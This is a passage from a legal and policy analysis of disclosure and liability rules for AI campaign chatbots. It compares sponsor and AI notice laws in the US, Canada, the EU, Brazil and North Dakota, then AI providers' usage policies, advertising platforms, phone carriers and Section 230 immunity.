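In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gap that the Directive leaves. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law and was not limited to physical harm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the Parliament now disagree about bringing such rules back. One Green member told her colleagues that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison fits the pharmacy better than the campaign, because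 a false claim about a conviction does not cause physical injury.

Campaigns are a special problem for any rule that holds the sponsor liable first, because they are temporary. A campaign committee tries to spend all its money by election day, and many committees close soon afterwards. An opponent who wins a libel judgment three years later may be unable to collect from the committee, even though the vendor and the model provider are still in business.

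## Telling voters who is speaking: sponsor and AI notices

The opponent in the running example can pursue a campaign committee before it closes only if he knows which committee sent the message. Many countries require a *sponsor notice* on political advertising, usually a name after the words "paid for by" or "authorised by", so that voters, rivals and regulators know whom to hold responsible. The notice doesn't guarantee that the content is accurate, so a message with a lawful notice can still contain the conviction claim.

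Voters often don't know who is texting them. Javaid spoke to a Cleveland woman who gets up to five political texts a day and has no idea who sends them. Naming the sponsor matters most when a bot discusses a candidate who didn't hire it. A Wisconsin voter who received texts about Chris Taylor's record could easily have thought Taylor sent them, unless the texts named the sponsor, Defend Our Courts. A sponsor notice also helps prove attribution, because a campaign that puts its name on a conversation has held the bot out as speaking for it.

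An *AI notice* tells the voter that a machine is writing, and a sponsor notice names the sponsor. A voter can get one notice without the other and so learn only one of these facts.

American courts accept sponsor notices fairly readily. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld them by eight votes to one because they help voters judge what they hear. But in 1995 it had struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, in the case of a woman who had handed out her own leaflets against a school tax. A professional texting operation is much closer to *Citizens United* than to her case.

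### "Paid for by" in US federal elections

The FEC writes the detailed rules for federal races, and eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, has the current text. Political committees, which include every Senate candidate's campaign committee, must put a sponsor notice on:

- their "public communications";
- their websites and internet applications, if the general public can use them;
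- any email of which they send more than 500 substantially similar copies.

Other people and groups need a notice in fewer cases, mainly when a public communication calls for a candidate's election or defeat or asks for contributions. If the Senate campaign pays for a message, the notice must state that. An outside group acting without the candidate must give its full name and a street address, phone number or website, and state that no candidate authorised the message.

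According to FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, public communications include broadcasts, newspaper advertisements, billboards, and mailings or phone banks with more than 500 substantially similar letters or calls in 30 days. They also include messages that somebody pays to place or promote on another person's website, app or device. Here is how the rules seem to apply to the Senate campaign:

| What the campaign does | Does it need a sponsor notice? |
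|---|---|
| Puts the bot on its own website | Yes, on the site |
| Pays a news site to host the bot's chat window | Yes, where readers see it without clicking |
| Emails one letter to 501 voters | Yes |
| Has the bot write 10,000 different emails | Probably not |
| Texts a staffer's opening line to a million voters | Unclear |
| Has the bot answer the voters who text back | Unclear, but less likely |

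The 10,000 emails fall outside the rule because it covers only "substantially similar" messages. In its rules on mailings and phone banks, the FEC uses this phrase for messages that share a template and differ only in details such as the recipient's name or town. A bot that writes to one voter about farm subsidies and to another about refunds isn't filling in a template. The rule counts copies to measure how many people a campaign reaches. That worked when copying was the only way to reach thousands of people, but a campaign with a language model can now send each of them a different message.

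It is unclear whether political text messages need a sponsor notice. The FEC's list has no entry for them, but it ends with a general category of public political advertising that could include them. In 2002 the FEC let a company send political texts without a notice, under an exception meant for bumper stickers and pens, because a text then had room for only about 160 characters. Phones now join longer messages together, so that reason is weaker. A lawyer could also argue that a voter's phone is "another person's digital device" on which the campaign pays to place its words. The FEC added that phrase in a 2022 final rule published on GovInfo, but the rule was about internet advertising, and ordinary texts travel over the phone network.

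Even where a bot clearly needs a notice, the rules don't address long conversations. A notice must be clear and conspicuous, which rules out one that readers can easily overlook. If the full notice would fill more than a quarter of a small advertisement, the sponsor may use a short version with a link to the rest. These standards suit messages that readers take in at a glance. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that some people talk to its bots for hours, long after a notice in the first message has scrolled off the screen.

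### Canada's placement-cost test

Canada, by contrast, treats an online message as advertising only if placing it costs money or normally would. Elections Canada (2025), the agency that runs federal elections, calls this a "placement cost" in its January 2025 handbook for political parties. Advertising must carry a sponsor notice such as "Authorized by a registered agent of the XYZ Party of Canada". Large online platforms must also keep a copy of each advertisement in a public registry until two years after election day.

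The handbook expressly excludes free social media posts, emails, text messages and anything on the party's own website. A party can therefore run a bot on its site or by text without a sponsor notice and without entering the bot's replies in a registry. Paid banners that link to the bot need a notice, but the bot still doesn't. The handbook treats a paid banner that links to a free YouTube video the same way.

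The test makes some sense for a website. It separates paying to reach people from talking to people who chose to visit, and visitors to a party's site generally know whose it is. That reasoning doesn't apply to texts, because they arrive uninvited from unfamiliar numbers.

Auditors would learn about a party's bot from its spending reports, but voters talking to it might not learn who runs it. Parties must report what they spend on designing, developing and distributing online communications used during an election period, whether or not these count as advertising. For a website that existed before the election, they count what they paid for it or the cost of building an equivalent one, whichever is less, plus a share of the running costs. If the same method applies to a bot that cost C$80,000, would now cost C$50,000 to build and costs C$30,000 a year to run, then for a 36-day election period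 the party must count C$50,000 plus 36/365 of C$30,000, or about C$53,000, towards its spending limit.

### Lin's proposals

*Governing AI Persuasion*, a 2026 policy brief by Hause Lin for the Quebec research institute Mila, proposes closing this gap mostly with existing law. Lin, a computational social scientist at MIT, led some of the experiments the brief relies on. During Canada's 2025 election, 1 in 11 voters who talked to a bot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated preference to him, and 1 in 13 who talked to a bot supporting Pierre Poilievre switched to him. The shifts were about 10 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 2 points for ordinary television and digital advertising. In the United States, about 30% of the initial effect remained after more than a month. In related experiments, the most persuasive models were also more likely to mislead.

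These results come from people who had agreed to talk to a bot for several minutes, and real campaigns reach far fewer such people. At a rate of 1 in 13, the 10,000 conversations in the Wisconsin campaign would have moved roughly 800 voters, which could decide a close local race but not many others.

Lin's plan has five parts:

1. Elections Canada would issue guidance that interactive AI systems promoting or opposing a party or candidate need disclosure.
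2. It would treat paid distribution of a bot as a placement cost. Examples are paying a website to host the chat window, paying a platform to promote it, or paying a distributor for each conversation.
3. It would ask parties to list their chatbot costs separately, from development and model access to human oversight.
4. During election and pre-election periods, Parliament would require a persistent notice that the user is talking to an AI, with the name of the political sponsor. Sponsors would also keep a written description of the bot's instructions for the authorities.
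5. The duty to show both notices would then apply all year round, because Canada's advertising rules lapse between elections while a bot can keep running.

The second part holds for paid hosting, since buying space for a chat window is much like buying space for a banner. Lin also suggests that each reply might count as a small placement, because the sponsor pays the model provider for the computing behind it. This goes too far, because the payment buys the words, not access to an audience. By the same logic, a party would be "placing" every email it paid somebody to write. Elections Canada already exempts texts sent over mobile networks, although sending them in bulk costs money.

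The fourth and fifth parts would help voters more. A persistent notice stays in view during a long conversation, and if it also names the sponsor, a voter who finds a mistake knows whom to tell. Text messages have no fixed place for a notice, so the bot would probably have to repeat it periodically. The brief does not specify this.

Parliament has since changed Canada's election law without adopting these notices. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) received royal assent on 18 June. Its official summary, in Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (2026) (the law's long title), covers foreign influence, false information and privacy policies, but lists no sponsor or AI notice. In 2024, the Chief Electoral Officer recommended that all electoral communications made with AI carry a label.

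Chris Tenove, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, told a parliamentary committee in May that such labels might help but were "not essential at this time". In the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*, Tenove argues that enforcement would be difficult and that the real problem is misleading content, whoever or whatever made it. That is a fair objection to labelling every AI-edited photograph, but a weaker one to labelling a bot, because the sponsor knows where its bot is running, and a voter who knows she is talking to a machine may tell it less, or believe it less, than she would a volunteer.

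The new Act may still affect bots that pose as candidates. Its impersonation offence covers anyone who, with intent to mislead, falsely represents themselves to be a candidate. It exempts obvious parody and satire, but not impersonation with the candidate's consent. A staffer who sets up a bot to insist that it's the candidate in person arguably falls within this wording, though Parliament presumably had in mind people who impersonate candidates without their consent.

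### Two notices in the European Union

The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, have applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission explains that political advertisements need a clear label and information about who paid. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* quotes a definition that includes messages prepared or delivered by or for a political actor "through in-house activities". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* notes an exception for a political actor's purely private or purely commercial messages. The regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, mentions mobile applications, computer games and "other digital interfaces". Because the rules reach this far and have no placement-cost test, a party's own bot falls within them much more easily than within Canada's.

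The regulation defines the sponsor as the person at whose request, or on whose behalf, someone prepares or publishes the advertisement. The definition doesn't depend on who controls the wording, so a party would still be the sponsor even if it showed that its vendor had configured the bot. Applied to Wisconsin, the definition would make Defend Our Courts the sponsor, not Taylor or Convos. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* adds that the notices must include the sponsor's contact details.

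It's less clear how to label a conversation. The labelling duties fall mainly on advertising firms and publishers, and a party that answers voters with its own software may use neither. It's also unclear whether every reply is a separate advertisement. The sensible reading would be to require one label that stays visible throughout the chat, since voters won't want the legal information repeated after every reply.

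The AI notice comes from another law, the EU's AI Act. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that its Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and that the Digital Omnibus amendments deferred only certain duties. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that Article 50 applies regardless of an AI system's risk category, so a campaign can't avoid it by arguing that its bot is low-risk.

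Three of the duties could affect a campaign bot:

- **Chatbots.** People must learn, at the latest when the conversation starts, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on whoever develops the system, or has it developed and puts it into service under their own name. That will usually be the vendor, but it could be a party that commissions a bot and runs it as its own.
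- **Text on matters of public interest.** According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), deployers must disclose that AI generated the text unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. A campaign can't use that exception for replies nobody reads before they go out. But the duty concerns published text, and a private answer to one voter may not be published.
- **Marking.** Systems that generate text must mark it as artificial in a form that software can detect. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. This may help researchers and platforms, but a voter reading her phone won't see it.

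The exception for obvious cases is unlikely to cover a "candidate persona" like the one Subtext and aKillion sell, because it is designed to sound like a particular person. Breaches of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For most political parties, €15 million is the larger amount.

### Brazil forbids conversations with a simulated candidate

Brazil's top electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, writes detailed rules for each election. Its *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) lets campaigns use chatbots and avatars to communicate with people, but requires an explicit, prominent notice that the content is artificial and which technology produced it. It also forbids simulating a conversation with the candidate or another real person. If a campaign breaks either rule, the platform or a court must remove the content or shut down the service at once.

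In Brazil, a campaign's bot may therefore introduce itself as a virtual assistant if it carries the notice, but it may not text "Hi, it's Maria, what do you care about most?" if Maria is the candidate, even with a notice and her consent. The court also forbids campaigns to help or harm a candidate with deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's voice or image, even with that person's permission.

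This is the only rule in the four systems that deals directly with the persona, and it seems easier to apply than a test based on cost or the number of copies, because a court needs only to read the chat. Some cases will still be borderline, such as a bot that has the candidate's first name, photograph and favourite jokes but never quite claims to be her. A campaign that wants to stay safe has to give the bot a name other than the candidate's.

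The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) tightened the rules before the general election in October. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the resolution prohibits new synthetic content that uses a candidate's image, voice or statements, even if the content is labelled. The rule refers to publishing and republishing, so it may not cover a bot's private replies, but a cautious campaign would switch the bot off for those four days. Brazil's exemption for private messages covers only messages that individuals send consensually, so it does not cover a party's bot.

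The 2026 resolution also lets judges shift the burden of proof when the complainant would find it excessively difficult to show the manipulation. The campaign must then prove how and at which stages it used AI, and that the information was true. For the conviction claim, this would reverse the American rule, which requires the opponent to prove both falsity and a guilty state of mind.

Another new rule bans providers of AI systems from recommending or ranking candidates, even when a user asks. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, describes it as a blanket ban on voting advice from chatbots. Erikson agrees that something had to be done but objects that the ban ignores how well chatbots can reach people who find party platforms hard to use. Read literally, the ban might also stop a vendor's campaign bot from asking for votes. A court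 is unlikely to read it that way, because the same body of rules permits campaign chatbots, which would be of little use if they could not recommend their own candidate.

Regional courts still apply the chatbot rule. A guide for the 2026 elections from São Paulo's electoral court, TRE-SP, repeats it, and training slides from Mato Grosso's electoral court, TRE-MT, summarise it as allowing chatbots with a warning and banning simulation.

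### What North Dakota's law covers

Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The enrolled text of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), the version both chambers passed, doesn't support the North Dakota claim for bots that only send text.

The bill requires political communications to display the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" if they contain "images, graphics, videos, audio, text, or other digital content" made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". The impersonation condition applies to everything in the list, so it seems to exclude text messages, which make no sound and show no face. The word "text" in the list may explain why people think the law covers texting bots.

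Subsection 2 exempts content "solely using artificial intelligence for text generation", even if words on a screen count as visual. The exemption applies only if there is no new impersonation of "human likeness or voice". A lawyer could argue that a persona imitates the candidate's voice in the literary sense, but in a law about what people see and hear, "voice" almost certainly means sound. FindLaw's *Use of artificial intelligence* gives the same wording under section 16.1-10-04.2 of the state's code, so the exemption did become law.

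The law does cover some bots, including any that phones voters in a synthetic human voice. Such a bot needs the notice, apparently even if the voice isn't a real person's, because the bill refers to impersonating "a human" and not a candidate. The Senate campaign's texts would need a notice if they included an AI-made picture of its candidate waving. The bill requires the notice to be prominent but doesn't say it must appear in the first message.

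### California, New Jersey and the federal question

California's 2018 bot law, as enacted, forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so influence a purchase or a vote. A sponsor that clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law. This gives campaigns a strong reason to put a notice in the first message, but the law does not require one, and a campaign that left it out through carelessness would lack the required intent. The law also defines "online" by reference to public websites and applications, so whether the law covers ordinary text messages is arguable.

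New Jersey may go further. According to Javaid, a proposal there in July 2026 would have required campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election-related information. That requirement would apply to all three false statements in the running example, because it depends on what the bot does rather than whether it resembles a person.

The Senate campaign, unlike a campaign for governor, could also object that a state can't regulate its notices at all. The FEC says that notices on messages about only federal candidates don't have to comply with state or local notice laws. That guidance concerns statements of who paid for and authorised a message, and it isn't settled whether the exemption would also apply to a state's AI notice law. The appeals court that let Minnesota investigate WinRed, despite the objection that federal election law took priority, also covers North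 Dakota.

### State deepfake laws and the First Amendment

Most state legislation on AI in elections is about deepfakes. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a lower count of at least 29 from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The most common type of law requires a label. Some states, including Maryland and Texas, ban realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters, and others, such as Montana and Virginia, let people sue over the use of their likeness.

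Hardly any of these laws apply to the Senate campaign's texts. They generally target false pictures and recordings of candidates, and many apply only for a period before the election, typically 60 to 120 days according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to add "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", but only to images, audio and video. The campaign made its conviction claim about the opponent in writing. If it had made a fake video of him confessing to fraud, he could have used a deepfake law in most states that have one.

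Courts have also begun to strike these laws down. California's AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content made with AI. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. According to WashU Law, a federal judge suspended most of it in October 2024 for violating the First Amendment. The law allowed parodies that carried a label, but the label's text had to be as large as the largest text in the video, which the judge observed would fill the whole screen in Kohls's case. He left in force a narrower requirement for audio-only recordings. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, courts have since overturned laws in California and Hawaii for failing to exempt satire.

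An AI notice on a campaign bot could still be lawful under these rulings. A line such as "automated assistant for the Smith campaign" is short and factual, and it leaves the message intact. A campaign bot is also not satire. But a law requiring long warnings after every reply would risk the objection that succeeded in Kohls's case, because the notice would crowd out the speech.

### What notices do to trust and persuasion

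There is little evidence on notices for campaign chatbots. FiftyPlusOne describes an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which added AI notices to real and fake videos. Viewers distrusted videos with a notice significantly more. When they spotted the notice, they were generally less receptive to the message, although they also paid closer attention. Because some of the labelled videos were real, the experiment suggests that a notice can cast doubt on accurate content. However, viewers were judging whether footage was genuine, which differs from deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer about refunds.

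Labels may affect written messages differently. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy proposals. They told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. Most believed the label they saw, but the arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups. The AI label may not have put readers off because an argument can still be good if a machine wrote it, whereas labeling a video as artificial undermines it as evidence that something happened.

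If the Stanford result carries over to texting, campaigns lose little by disclosing that they use bots. Josh Justice, the chief executive of the texting company Peerly, is less convinced, however. He told Javaid that a notice makes AI texting more ethical but "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing", which was to connect volunteers with voters. A vendor that agrees that notices defeat this purpose has a commercial reason to make them as inconspicuous as the law allows.

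Neither experiment tested whether a notice helps people catch false statements. It may not, because an AI notice, like an accuracy warning, doesn't tell a voter which answers are wrong. A sponsor's name and contact details are probably more useful to her. They won't show her that the text-voting claim is false, but once a neighbour or an election official corrects her, she can get the campaign to stop its bot from repeating it to other voters.

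## Rules set by model providers, platforms and carriers

A campaign can obey every law on notices and still lose its bot overnight if it breaks the rules of a company it depends on. The model provider, the advertising platform and the phone carrier all require the sponsor or its vendor to accept their terms before supplying anything. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so it doesn't limit how strict these private contracts can be.

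### What the model providers allow

The Senate campaign would break OpenAI's rules if it ran its texting bot on an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Its examples include campaign texts and public chatbots that talk to voters or donors. The ban covers individualised messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". A campaign may still use the model to summarise polls, write internal memos or draft a speech for a person to deliver.

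Tech Policy Press contrasted the broad ban in OpenAI's usage policies with the company's statements about the midterms. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* prohibits only scaled messaging and allows "human-directed work". The help page reconciles the two by defining the broad term narrowly.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and has no general ban on campaigning. It forbids mass automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin", content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, and hiding who sponsors a message meant to sway public opinion. Any public-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. For texting bots, this requirement is stricter than North Dakota's statute, and it applies even in states with no disclosure law.

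Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, has no rule specifically on campaigning, but it bars impersonating a person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a campaign run a chatbot for voters? | No | Yes, if it discloses that it is an AI | No specific rule |
| May the bot pose as a candidate? | No impersonation | Not if it falsely appears to come from the candidate | Not without disclosure, if the aim is to deceive |
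| Must the bot say that it is an AI? | No express duty in the usage policies | Yes | No, but nobody may claim, in order to deceive, that a human alone wrote the text |
| Does an accidental falsehood about voting break the rules? | The bot breaks them already | Yes, read literally | No, because nobody meant to deceive |

Anthropic's policy, in the last row, forbids using its model Claude to generate "false or misleading information" about candidates or voting procedures, and it doesn't mention intent. A campaign that uses Claude would therefore be in breach over both the conviction claim and the text-voting claim, even though Anthropic's own product invented them. I doubt Anthropic would suspend a customer over one bad reply, but the wording would allow it.

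Outside politics, the strictest rules concern professional advice. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation about a dose of medicine before a customer receives it. OpenAI prohibits tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The pharmacy's bot from the product liability example would break both rules even if its advice were correct. These rules restrict a shop's refund bot much less.

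### The Dean Phillips bot

The first known case of a provider enforcing such a rule against a political bot came in January 2024, when Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had started We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited money but must act independently of the candidate). According to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*, hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave it $1 million. The committee hired Delphi, a start-up, to build a bot that talked to visitors at Dean.Bot in a voice like Phillips's.

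The website carried a notice identifying the bot as "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips" and a warning that it might "say things that are wrong, incorrect, or shouldn't be said" (Spectrum News, 2024). But the rules OpenAI published that month prohibited applications for political campaigning and chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates.

When The Washington Post asked the committee about those rules, Krisiloff told the paper on Thursday 18 January that he had asked Delphi to remove ChatGPT from the bot and use open-source technology instead. The new version stayed online until late on Friday, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi took the bot down. New Hampshire's primary was the following Tuesday. OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its bans on campaigning and on impersonating a person without consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly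 believed the bot was acceptable, apologised to OpenAI and the committee, and changed its own terms to exclude all political organisations.

OpenAI acted because of the type of bot, and neither news report mentions the bot saying anything false. It suspended the vendor, Delphi, because the committee had no developer account to suspend. According to Krisiloff, the bot no longer used ChatGPT when it went offline, so OpenAI could not have disabled it directly. Delphi presumably gave in because the rest of its business needed OpenAI's models. A committee running an open-source model on its own servers could have ignored the suspension.

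Today, whether Dean.Bot was allowed would depend on the provider. OpenAI would still forbid it. Google's policy would probably allow it, because the site disclosed what the bot was. Anthropic's policy is harder to apply, because the label told visitors they weren't hearing the real Phillips but, in the wording Spectrum News quotes, didn't name the committee behind the bot.

### How the rules have changed since 2024

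OpenAI has rewritten its usage policies twice since 2024 in ways that affect all customers, but has kept its ban on campaigning. Anthropic has loosened its rules. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a complete ban on using Claude for campaigning or lobbying. In 2025 Anthropic replaced its broad restrictions on political content with narrower ones, which still barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic has since removed this clause. A committee that used Claude to text voters it had classed as undecided would have broken the 2024 rules, might have broken the 2025 rules, and would now comply if it disclosed the bot and its sponsor.

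In other respects the rules became stricter. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, so the company gathered its scattered rules on deception into one section. Rijo also points out that under the enforcement clause the company used to act if it learned of a violation and now may act if it suspects one, though it has added a warning to the possible responses.

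Both companies gave customers about a month's notice of their autumn 2026 changes, which took effect after the midterms. But the usage policies don't promise any notice, so a campaign that built its bot to comply with one version could breach the next a week before election day.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes automated classifiers for detecting violations and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. The company also tested its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the rates were 94% and 90%, respectively. These tests measure resistance to people who want something harmful, so they don't cover unintended errors,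 such as a campaign's bot misstating the campaign's refund rules.

### Advertising platforms

A sponsor that advertises its bot must also follow the advertising platform's rules. Google and Meta check the identity of election advertisers in the United States and display who paid. They also require these advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic pictures, video and audio, Google since late 2023 and Meta since January 2024. Advertisers don't have to disclose generated text, and the rules apply to the advertisement, not to what the bot tells a voter who clicks through.

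Google tightened its position on impersonation in November 2026. *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even if they disclose it. *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google suspends violators on detection, without warning. Google's rules for its generative models, however, allow impersonation with explicit disclosure. It seems a committee could therefore use Google's model to build a labelled imitation of a candidate, then lose its advertising account for running ads for it in the imitated voice. A campaign that imitates its own candidate with consent may not be impersonating anyone.

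Some platforms refuse political advertising. OpenAI doesn't allow it in ChatGPT. Google and Meta stopped selling it in the European Union by October 2025, saying the EU's regulation of such advertising was too difficult or uncertain to follow. The regulation was intended to show voters who pays for political advertisements, but it helped to remove them from the largest platforms. European parties may respond by putting more effort into free posts, websites and bots, where it's less clear how the regulation's labels should work.

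### Phone carriers

In the United States, a sponsor whose software sends texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers must first register under a system called 10DLC, for "ten-digit long code". The sponsor's vendor submits the sponsor's legal name, the purpose of the texts and sample messages to The Campaign Registry, a company that keeps the records for the carriers. Political committees also prove their identity through Campaign Verify, a non-profit organisation. By early 2025 the main carriers were blocking texts from unregistered senders.

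Registration creates a record linking a phone number to a sponsor, which could help an investigator trace the conviction claim. The voter can't see that record on her phone, so it doesn't help her much. Carriers' rules mostly concern consent, spam and fraud, and their filters look for signs of these, which a single polite reply with the wrong voting instructions doesn't have.

Voice calls in the same New Hampshire primary are a clearer example. Two days before the vote, people received calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to take part. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the phone network, agreed to pay $1 million. It was at fault for vouching for the caller's number without proper checks, regardless of the recording's content.

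### Why the channel is seldom liable

American law has long treated phone companies as carriers of other people's words. In a 1974 case, a man had leased equipment that played recorded accusations against a bishop to anyone who called the number. New York's highest court held that the telephone company had not published the accusations, even though the bishop had complained to it.

Online platforms have a statutory version of this protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider or user of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the ..." of information from somebody else. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that this protected AOL even after a man had told it that a user was posting cruel hoaxes in his name. Complaining first and suing later, as Robby Starbuck did, therefore fails against a platform that only hosts the statement. If a campaign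 staffer posts the bot's claim about a conviction on Facebook, the opponent can sue the campaign but not Meta.

California's AB 2655, passed in 2024, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive synthetic media about candidates near an election. Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, challenged the law, as did X, the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. In August 2025 the federal judge from Kohls's earlier case struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, so he didn't need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. States can still regulate the people who make such content, but after this ruling they will find it difficult to make platforms police it.

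### When the company's own model wrote the words

Section 230 protects a company only against liability for information that another person provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. A company whose model writes a sentence seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it.

The best argument for protection comes from search engines. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search for his name showed the words "indecency with a child" immediately before it. The phrase belonged to a different court case, listed next to his in the same document, and Google's software had cut out the text between them. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim, since Google had only trimmed and displayed someone else's text. The conviction claim arose similarly, from two accurate documents about different people.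 But every word in O'Kroley's search result came from the source, whereas the bot itself added the assertion that a court convicted the opponent, which no document in the campaign's folder contains.

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. OpenAI did not invoke the statute against Mark Walters, and Google did not invoke it against Starbuck, which suggests that their lawyers doubted it would protect them.

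The sponsoring campaign could claim immunity as a "user" of a computer service by arguing that the model provider supplied the false sentence. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but the campaign could reply that it contributed only accurate documents. I don't think this argument should succeed, because the campaign configured the bot to write messages in its name and sent them to voters itself. If it did succeed, and the provider then persuaded a court that its model merely rearranges other people's writing, nobody would be legally responsible for the sentence.

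### Broadcasters and candidates' advertisements

Section 315 of the Communications Act forbids radio and television stations to censor a broadcast by a legally qualified candidate. In 1956 A. C. Townley, a Senate candidate in North Dakota, used airtime on WDAY to accuse the state's Farmers Union of conspiring to set up a "Communist Farmers Union Soviet". The union sued WDAY, and in 1959 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a station cannot be liable for words the law forbids it to cut.

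This protection covers the candidate's own appearances, including advertisements that contain the candidate's voice or picture. But a station may refuse an outside group's advertisement and can be sued for running it, so lawyers for a candidate under attack often write to stations demanding that they stop running the advertisement. Stations then ask the group for evidence.

| Channel | Can it refuse the message? | Is it liable if the message defames someone? |
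|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster, candidate's advertisement | No | No |
| Broadcaster, outside group's advertisement | Yes | Possibly |
| Online platform hosting others' posts | Yes | No, under Section 230 |
| Phone carrier delivering texts | Yes, since it can block them | Very rarely |

Broadcasters are immune from liability for material they are required to carry, while platforms are immune even for material they could refuse. If the conviction claim appeared in a television ad, a committee like Defend Our Courts would probably have to show the station some proof, and a nervous station might drop the ad. The Senate campaign would face no such check if its candidate appeared on screen. A bot that made the claim by text would not face one either, because the carrier has no legal reason to read the message.

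### What a complaint to the provider can achieve

A model provider can stop a falsehood faster than any legal claim can. If the opponent sees a screenshot of the conviction claim on the Friday before the election, the provider could cut off the bot that evening, but an American court is very unlikely to stop it by Tuesday.

The opponent would first have to identify the provider. A sponsor notice doesn't name it, and Anthropic's policy states that an AI notice need not identify the company or the model. The campaign's vendor knows but has little reason to tell him. If he reaches the right company and it suspends the account, the campaign can take its documents and system prompt to another provider, or download an open model and run it on its own machines. Open models may come with licence conditions, but the developer can't shut down a copy running on the campaign's machines.

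A suspension also doesn't compensate anyone, so the donor doesn't get her $50 back. Because she has no contract with the provider, she almost certainly can't sue to enforce its usage policy.

The campaign is also at risk, because rivals could file complaints simply to get its bot switched off, and a provider that may act on suspicion doesn't have to hold a hearing. OpenAI lets customers appeal, but an appeal that succeeds after the election is no use to a campaign. The company also doesn't have to treat both sides alike. A provider that suspended one party's bots and tolerated the other's would face bad publicity, but the suspended campaign would have few grounds to sue under American law.

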